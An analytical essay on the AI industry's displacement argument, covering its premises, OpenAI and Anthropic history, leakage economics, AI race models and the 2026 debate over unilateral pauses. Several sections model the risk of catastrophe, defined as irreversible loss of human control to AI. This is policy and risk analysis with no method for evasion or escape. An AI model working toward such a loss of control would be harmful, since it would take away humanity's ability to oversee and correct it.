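# "If we don't build it, someone less careful will": evaluating the argument

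## What the argument claims and how AI companies have used it

The displacement argument claims that holding back from a risky activity is useless or harmful because a less careful supplier will fill the gap. AI companies use it to justify building, releasing or permitting things they consider dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this argument in the document it uses to shape its models' values and behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, but that Anthropic is building it anyway. It calls this a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to cede that ground to developers who care less about safety.

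An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A restriction is any decision by a company or government not to build, release, sell or allow something. A substitute is whatever people use instead of the restricted thing, or whoever supplies it.

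### Four premises

Written out in full, from the point of view of the company making it, the argument needs four premises:

1. Someone else will supply the thing anyway.
2. The other supplier is less careful than we are.
3. Our supplying it displaces theirs and does not merely add to it.
4. Our taking part does not make matters worse in other ways.

Any one of these can be false while the rest are true.

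The claim that someone else will supply the thing anyway leaves open how much they will supply and how soon. If the rival would supply half as much, or the same amount two years later, the restriction has still achieved something. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety research. Rivals also react to one another, and one that would slow down if you did would not supply the thing anyway. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promptly backed him. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then been working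 together on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). This cooperation falls well short of an agreement to supply less, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination face legal obstacles that only governments can clear.

A company that claims to be more careful than its rivals is judging its own carefulness. If the rival that replaces it is equally careful, a restriction leaves total harm about the same, and if the rival is more careful, stepping aside does some good. Even if the rival is less careful, holding back may not be a mistake. A rival that picks up a third of the abandoned use must cause more than three times as much harm per unit of use before the restriction increases total harm.

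The argument assumes displacement, the premise that people most often skip. A company displaces a worse product when it wins over that product's users, but it adds to the total when it brings in people who would otherwise have used nothing. Elon Musk was a co-chair of OpenAI at its founding. He resigned in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023, according to the timeline in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all carried on. The number of companies does not settle whether displacement occurred, since each newcomer may have taken customers, researchers or money that would have gone to a rival. But four labs now compete where the original worry concerned one, and that increase matters to any argument from displacement.

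The last premise covers side effects in general, mainly that building AI speeds up its development. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. That is a journalist's guess about what would have happened otherwise, but Amodei conceded in November 2026 that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A developer's work can also reach the people it fears. In July 2017 Musk forwarded to OpenAI's founders an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI, with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." If he was right, a careful lab's success could make a careless one stronger.

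### Three versions of the argument

"If we don't, someone else will" can mean at least three things, and speakers slide between them.

Sometimes the argument means that holding back makes no difference. This version assumes that rivals would supply the same amount just as soon, but not that they would be any less careful. Musk gave a clear example in June 2025 when he explained why he had stopped dragging his feet on AI. He said "it's happening whether I do it or not", so he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him and sketches the same reasoning in an individual researcher. If the researcher quits, OpenAI builds the dangerous system without them, and if OpenAI shuts down, Google builds it, so they may as well take the salary. According to the supplement, this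 reasoning explains only part of what people at the labs do, and habituation to risk and plain optimism explain more. As an argument, it only removes an objection to taking part. The reason to take part has to come from somewhere else, such as the money, or in Musk's case the wish to be alive to see it happen.

A stronger version of the argument holds that restraint makes things worse. For that to be true, the rival must be less careful, and the company's own product must actually displace the rival's. Amodei's September essay makes this kind of argument when it says that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These two outcomes rest on opposite assumptions about whether others will build AI. To the extent that others build it anyway, humanity gets many of the benefits from them. To the extent that nobody else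 does, the benefits are lost, but the premise that someone else will supply it fails. A company that is unsure what others will do can worry about both outcomes, but it cannot count both in full at once.

The remaining version holds that a company could do good by influencing how other companies behave, even if it took no users from them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this as the theory behind Anthropic's founding. Other companies could adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic published, and its responsible practices would attract talent, which would press competitors to match them, a dynamic he calls the race to the top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in it. This is one chief executive's testimony about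 his own company's good effects, but outsiders could check it by looking at which practices rivals adopted and when.

Some companies say both that stopping would make no difference, because rivals would continue anyway, and that taking part lets them influence rivals by example. These claims are in tension, and a company that makes both needs to explain why rivals would copy its safety practices but not its restraint. Amodei partly explains this by arguing that visible good practice helps a company hire and sell, and that a leading company has more influence on its rivals. A company that stops gives up that position. The strength of this answer depends on how much the influence is worth compared with the acceleration that comes with leading, and he does not estimate either.

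### OpenAI, its Charter and Anthropic

Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, also suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under the start-up investor Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Altman didn't explain why Google was a bad candidate. Musk gave a reason the following February, when he wrote that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". So from the start, "less careful" covered both the worry that a rival would build AI unsafely and the worry that it would succeed and then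 hold too much power.

None of this appeared in public. OpenAI (2015) named no competitor in its founding announcement and wrote only that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest.

To be a counterweight to Google, though, OpenAI had to be large, and the private emails are largely about that. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, listed what the company needed in order to build safe AGI: the best results in the field every year, a jump from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically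 valuable work.) Musk came to doubt that OpenAI could manage it. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he called Tesla, his car company, the only path that could hope to compete, and put even its chance of "being a counterweight to Google" at small but not zero. The argument's premises conflict here, because a careful lab has to be large to displace anyone, but one large enough to displace Google has to compete for the same money, chips and people, which speeds up the race.

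The founders also had trouble agreeing on who counted as careful. In September 2017, while they were negotiating a for-profit structure, Musk asked for initial control of the company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Less than two years after setting out to get ahead of a developer they didn't trust, the two suspected they might be creating another. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, during a lawsuit with Musk, and the selection favors its side, but the messages do date from 2017.

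In the 2018 OpenAI Charter, the company said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Brockman had made the underlying point more bluntly in an email that January, writing that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies.

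The clause reverses the displacement argument. If the other developer is careful, competing with it only adds danger, so the careful choice is to stop competing. OpenAI makes no commitment in the clause about careless rivals, and the clause doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is careful. OpenAI also makes the influence version of the argument a few lines later in the Charter, where it says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

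OpenAI later described the clause, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one about assisting other organisations instead of racing them late in AGI development. The clause is missing from the company's newest statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026. In it, Altman expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) read the omission as the end of the promise to step aside. That may go a little far, since OpenAI has not visibly withdrawn the commitment and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

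Anthropic's founders included several people who had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. Their first full public rationale, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), focused more on research than on rivals. The company argued that safety research needs frontier models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and, if the danger is real, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models too. It acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid hastening progress.

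Critics think Anthropic has pushed the frontier more than it led people to expect. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. It later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as doing so. It is hard to verify what impression the leaders gave. In the 2023 text, Anthropic made a narrower promise and also warned against being so cautious that safety-minded labs fell far behind.

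By January 2026 the displacement argument came first, in the passage about powerful AI coming regardless. Askell and colleagues are franker about its weak point than most people who use it. They write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, which means that present competition, not the technology itself, makes powerful AI inevitable. In his November 2026 account, Amodei put influence first again. That account is also a recollection, written years after the event by someone defending the result, so it deserves less weight as evidence of motive than the OpenAI emails.

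The less careful rival has changed from Google, for Altman in 2015, to authoritarian states, for Amodei in 2026. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because those states might build the technology first. *Making Sense of the Death Race* reports that AI researchers give China as their reason and objects that nobody said so when OpenAI began. Musk's email of July 2017 shows that China came up inside OpenAI fairly early, though his worry there was that China would acquire OpenAI's work. The change of rival does not refute the argument, because the world did change, but the premise needs fresh evidence about each new rival.

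### What companies use it to decide

Founding a lab is a decision about what capabilities to build. Companies also use the argument when they decide what content and uses to allow, and what to release and in what form.

A dispute over military use shows how quickly a substitute can appear. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for the military. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February, as Desmarais recounts, and some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. OpenAI thus supplied what Anthropic had refused, at least in some form, but the speed of the deal does not show whether OpenAI was less careful.

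Decisions about release depend on what is already available. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed, when a release would add less to what people already had. In its early years, OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an older text generator, which Altman now calls "a misplaced worry". Unlike other kinds of release, published weights can't be recalled, so an open-weight model remains available as a substitute whatever its maker later decides. In January 2016, Sutskever conceded to Musk that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He said OpenAI should become less open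 as it got closer to building AI.

The same premise can hold for one of these decisions and fail for another. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another within a minute. But few organisations have the money to replace a missing frontier lab. Musk already thought in 2018 that staying relevant would take billions of dollars a year.

The evidence also differs. When a government bans a product in some places but not others, researchers can compare what people did in each place. These natural experiments, which use a real event in place of random assignment, can measure how many people found a substitute and sometimes how much harm the substitute did. Researchers can't make such a comparison to test Amodei's claim that Anthropic has lowered the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company, because Anthropic's founding happened once and affected the whole industry.

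## How to calculate whether holding back reduces harm

### The break-even condition

Suppose that people use a product Q times a year and that each use does an average harm h. If the supplier withdraws the product, harm of hQ disappears, but some of the users go elsewhere. The replacement rate, r, is the share of the withdrawn use that substitutes take up. The relative harm, k, is the harm of one unit of the substitute divided by the harm of one unit of the original. The substitutes bring back harm of rQ × kh, so total harm changes by

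hQ(rk − 1).

A restriction reduces total harm when r times k is below 1, breaks even when it equals 1, and raises total harm when it is above 1.

If a substitute is 50% more harmful than the original, k = 1.5. When substitutes replace 60% of the use (r = 0.6), rk is 0.9 and total harm falls by 10%. When they replace 80% (r = 0.8), rk is 1.2 and total harm rises by 20%. A company that says the alternative is worse than its own product is right in both cases, but withdrawing the product still reduces harm in the first.

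Measuring k takes care because the people who switch may not be typical. Suppose half of a product's use is harmless and the other half does harm of 2h per use, for an average of h. If a restriction ends the harmless half and moves the harmful half to a substitute that is no more dangerous to any given person, r is 0.5, but k is 2 because each use that moved does twice the average harm. This makes rk equal to 1, so the restriction has not reduced total harm even though it has halved total use.

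### Lost benefits and delay

People also lose something when a useful product goes. Let each use bring a benefit b, and suppose the substitute is just as useful. The restriction then costs bQ(1 − r) in benefits, and it is worthwhile only if

h(1 − rk) > b(1 − r).

In the case where r = 0.6 and k = 1.5, the restriction saves 10% of the harm and loses 40% of the benefits. Each use must therefore do more than four times as much harm as good before the restriction pays. If nobody had found a substitute, it would have been enough for the harm to exceed the benefit. A worse substitute can thus spoil the case for a restriction well before rk reaches 1. (The sum also treats harm and benefit as interchangeable, which is hard to accept when the benefits go to users and the harm falls on other people.)

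When one developer holds back, a rival would often supply the same product later. A year's delay prevents a year of harm if the harm is recurring. If the danger is a one-time event, the delay postpones it by a year, but the danger will be just as large unless somebody uses that year to reduce it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, has two sources. Running an AI model of a given strength carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one carries risk for each step up in capability. Slowing down without learning anything makes catastrophe more likely, because the lab takes the same steps but spends more months exposed to the monthly risk.

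The delay needed depends on how quickly safety research works, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge must cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57 to bring it under a ceiling close to 1% a month. That requires nearly six halvings, each taking 2.9 months if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. The scenario allows 30 months before a rival could catch up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a different guess about productivity would change them a lot. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk also rests on a guess about how productive safety research is.

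### How economists estimate the replacement rate

Climate policy economists have studied the replacement rate for years and call it leakage. When one country or company cuts its output of oil or carbon, others increase theirs, and leakage is the share of the cut that these increases offset.

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive it for oil from supply and demand. Suppose an owner shuts a well and removes one barrel from the market. The price rises. For each dollar of increase, other producers pump S more barrels and buyers give up D barrels, so the price has to rise by 1/(S + D) dollars to close the gap. Other producers then replace

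r = S/(S + D)

of the missing barrel, and buyers do without the rest. If producers and buyers respond equally to price, r is one half. For r to reach 1, buyers would have to ignore the price completely, or producers would have to be able to supply any amount more at the same price.

The "it makes no difference" version of the displacement argument assumes that r and k both equal 1. The US Bureau of Land Management used it to justify approving four coal leases in Wyoming, reasoning that refusing them would not lower national carbon dioxide emissions. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in a 2017 opinion by Judge Briscoe. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, the court found that the agency lacked the data to support its conclusion, and that the assumption of perfect substitution was in any case "irrational".

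Prest and Fell's team also estimate something close to k, because some oil is dirtier than other oil. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions over its life. If similar oil sands replace it, not producing it saves about 280 kilograms net, which implies that r is about 0.57. If the replacement comes from a random mix of the world's fields, the saving rises to about 350 kilograms, which implies that k is about 0.8. Across all the sources of oil they considered, the net saving was typically 40 to 50% of a barrel's gross emissions, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations. These are model results, since nobody can directly observe how producers elsewhere respond to one closed well.

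Studies of carbon pricing usually measure leakage in tonnes of emissions, which combines r and k into a single number, and a restriction breaks even when that number reaches 100%. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected 25 modelling studies and found estimates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used trade data from 49 countries and found a median of 3% and a mean of 14%. It also found that carbon taxes and trading systems raise both the volume of imports and their carbon intensity, so a restriction can increase both r and k.

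Leakage depends heavily on the size of whoever holds back. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimated leakage of around 70% for a carbon tax in Denmark alone. In one study that Chen and colleagues review, leakage through trade falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort. A small supplier should expect rivals to replace most of what it withdraws if it acts alone, but not if it acts with its largest rival. Leakage can also be negative, because carbon pricing encourages cleaner technology, which then spreads to places without a carbon price. If Anthropic's race to the top works as Amodei describes, it is a case of negative leakage.

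All of this needs adjustment before it applies to AI. Many chatbots are free, so a company's withdrawal doesn't discourage use by raising prices, and this makes r higher. k may also vary far more for AI than for oil. Where a natural experiment exists, researchers can measure r without supply and demand curves.

### When the harm is a single catastrophe

The calculation so far adds up many small harms. It does not fit the worry behind the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is that whoever first builds a very powerful AI might cause an irreversible disaster. That risk depends on who builds it first and how carefully each developer works while trying to, rather than on a number of units of use.

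Suppose a careless developer working alone would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20%. A careful developer enters and arrives first half the time. Competition makes both of them hurry, so the risk is 12% if the careful one is first and 26% if the careless one is. The total is then

0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 26% = 19%,

and entry has helped by one percentage point. If competition pushes the careless developer's risk up to 30% instead, the total is 21% and entry has done harm. The careful developer is far safer than its rival in both cases.

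Entry lowers the risk by 8 points if the careful developer wins and raises it by 6 if the careful developer loses, so the careful developer needs to win at least 43% of the time to break even. If the careless developer's risk is 30%, that threshold rises to 56%. A developer using this argument therefore has to estimate its chance of winning and how much its presence makes the rival hurry, as well as its own safety record.

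The example also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If the careless developer kept going after the careful one succeeded, both systems would exist. With independent risks of 12% and 26%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 35%. Entry makes sense only if the winner can prevent the loser's system from being built or make it harmless. This is a more demanding form of the displacement premise.

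### How a race affects caution

The 12% and 26% in the example were made up. Researchers use race models to try to explain how such numbers arise. The models calculate how much safety a developer gives up when it expects others to do the same.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is low.

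Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team gains e by owning it. Against this, lower safety makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so every team chooses

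s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers s. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while the reward for edging ahead stays the same.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the two strongest teams. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety far enough below the leader's to make up the gap. The leader therefore sets its safety at the gap divided by e, the highest level that doesn't make this worthwhile for the runner-up. If e = 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

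With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because some teams learn that they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, and cut corners. Teams that don't know their own strength or their rivals' positions act on the average case.

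Extra teams make the race safer, however, if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when both µ and enmity are low.

The model supports one part of the case against entering a race, since an extra team usually makes everyone less careful. It can't settle the whole question, because its teams have the same values and differ only in skill, so it leaves out any benefit from having a more careful team win. Enmity also poses a problem for the displacement argument. A founder who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe has a high e, which in the model makes a team cut its own precautions, so the belief used to justify entering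 the race also makes the entrant more dangerous.

### Laggards and safety improvements

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and then the race is over. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, but its rival may deploy first.

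*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that is behind holds off if it is far behind or doesn't much mind losing. The danger is greater when the two states are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly capable, because its best hope is then to gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Under those conditions, the danger can fall if the laggard catches up. A careful entrant that overtakes a careless developer may put it in the laggard's position, which is one way the careless developer's risk could rise from 20% to 30%.

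An experiment offers some support for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general willingness to take risks mattered less. These results are suggestive at most, because they came from exploratory analysis and the participants were in a very different position from a company's board.

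In Stafford's model, safety improvements can backfire. In one worked case with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Safety research that cuts that chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would then deploy a version they had been holding back. A large enough improvement still helps, and so does almost any improvement when enmity is so high that the states would deploy regardless. But a careful lab that publishes its safety methods can't assume they will make rivals safer, since rivals may use them to go faster.

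### When rivals would slow down too

In all these models, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects others to do. Recent papers reach different conclusions about whether a large enough danger would make all developers stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that no catastrophe is large enough to deter players from racing. A disaster shared by everyone harms a developer equally whoever causes it, so it does not affect the choice between moving and waiting. This reasoning assumes that waiting does not make the disaster less likely, which is the first premise of the displacement argument.

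Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption and get a different answer. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a firm gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can be stable.

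That middle range matters most for the displacement argument. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down for a rival who will reciprocate ends up on a permanently safe path. If the same leader slows down for a rival who always races, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The technology, danger and profits are the same in both cases. In this range, "If we don't, someone else will" is true if both firms believe it and false if both believe otherwise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar choice facing two states and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

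Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous comes from a different setting, a race with a single choice, where learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners and no way to strike a bargain. When the race plays out over time, information lets each firm check that the other is keeping its side of the bargain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) adds that information can also lower the risk when a team learns it is hopelessly behind and gives up.

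Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint reduces the probability of catastrophe. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs racing, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If one of three labs slows sharply, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same slow pace would lower it to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

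The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute values. They count against the claim that one lab holding back alone makes things worse. But the labs in Gan's model all spend the same share of their computing power on safety, so the lab that slows down is no more careful than the ones it leaves in front. The rivals' reaction also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small relative to what each lab already stands to keep, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

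### The German atomic bomb

Every calculation above assumes that the rival exists and is roughly as strong as it looks. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong. Stafford and colleagues recount that physicists meeting at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 seriously considered that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. The calculation behind this fear later proved flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The physicists carried out the test anyway. Fear that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb was part of the reason for the project.

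The Allies were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, but Germany was barely competing and never came close to having one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes how, in general, a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

The earlier example shows how much this kind of mistake can increase risk. Entry by the careful developer reduced the risk from 20% to 19%, assuming the careless developer was real. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, the risk is 10% if the careful developer stays out. If the careful developer enters, and hurries because it believes it is in a race, the risk is 19% when the rival exists and 12% when it doesn't, an average of 15.5%. For entry to reduce the risk, the careful developer would have to be more than about 92% sure that the rival was real. It could be less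 sure if entry reduced the risk by more. For example, if competition left the careless developer's risk at 20%, the threshold would be 75%.

Starting the Manhattan Project may still have been justified, because a German bomb would have been disastrous and the Allies could not tell in 1942 how far the German programme had progressed. The case for racing Germany had gone by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued and tested a bomb that July.

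## The dispute over whether a careful AI company should stop alone

Nazi Germany was barely competing to build a bomb, but today's AI companies have strong rivals. In the autumn of 2026, writers who mostly agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe argued over whether a company that takes the danger seriously should stop making its models more capable even if nobody else stops. In a unilateral pause like this, one company or country stops without a promise that others will. Most of these writers would have preferred a worldwide pause but disagreed about what to do without one. Amodei, who runs one of the companies they had in mind, opposed both kinds of pause.

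### How the race to the top is meant to work

Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. A company that learns to do these things well can therefore lower the risk from everyone's models, if others copy it.

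Amodei says that Anthropic's published methods and the competition for recruits put pressure on its rivals, as customers and journalists sometimes do. He also says that detailed public analyses of risk help society supervise the whole industry. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate them because nobody coordinates them.

Amodei also denies that the point is to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. This separates his argument from Altman's original case for OpenAI, which was about building AI before Google did. It doesn't remove the tension Amodei concedes, that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field.

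Amodei writes in a footnote to the same essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which makes that trade-off less stark. If it works nearly as well from a close second place, a careful company could keep most of its influence and do less to accelerate its rivals. Anthropic did something like this when it held back the first Claude until comparable models were public. The case for building the most capable model in the world depends on how much influence a company loses by following instead of leading, which Amodei doesn't say.

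Whether a careful company should stop alone also depends on whether anyone can build powerful AI safely. Amodei believes it is possible, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That concession is important because if nobody can build such a system safely, a careful developer's system is as deadly as a careless one's, the relative harm k is 1, and it no longer matters who builds it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

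Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is now missing.

### Alexander's fallback plan

The most discussed defence of staying in the race is Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), which came from outside the companies. It sorts strategies for surviving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, during which researchers would work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on ways to raise human intelligence.

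Plan C is for a world that can't agree on a global pause in time. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. When they are close to superintelligence, they pause together and work on alignment until a less careful company is about to overtake them, then release a system they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this burning the lead. He wants them to do it late so that their researchers can use very advanced AI to help. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if there is no global pause.

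He argues against a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As he defines it, SURA holds that careful companies must stop whatever their rivals do, that their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that careful countries should ban or heavily restrict AI even if other countries keep racing. He says its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

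In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument against stopping alone before attacking it. The argument is that Plan A is the best option but will probably fail, so Plan C worked in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. Stopping alone would wreck Plan C, because it would take the careful companies out of the lead and the alignment researchers out of the companies. It would also add little to the chance of a global pause, and might reduce it. This is the stronger version of the displacement argument, which holds that restraint makes things worse, here because a company that won't pause at all would take the last step before superintelligence.

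Unlike the race to the top that Amodei describes, Plan C needs the careful companies to be well ahead, not merely influential. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is following something close to Plan C. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 infers this from Anthropic's behaviour, and Amodei's account contradicts at least the claim that it is racing.

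### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked the weakest form of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. The lab defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It offers to adapt that definition as others join. Staff move to alignment work and to products built on existing models, so nobody has to be fired. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

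During this conditional pause, the company keeps most of what Plan C requires, including its researchers, revenue and computers, and it can return to the race. It gives up some of its lead to work on alignment earlier than Alexander would like. He argues that waiting for better AI would make each week of the pause more productive. Irving favors pausing early because it might persuade others, which a secret plan to stop at the last moment can't do.

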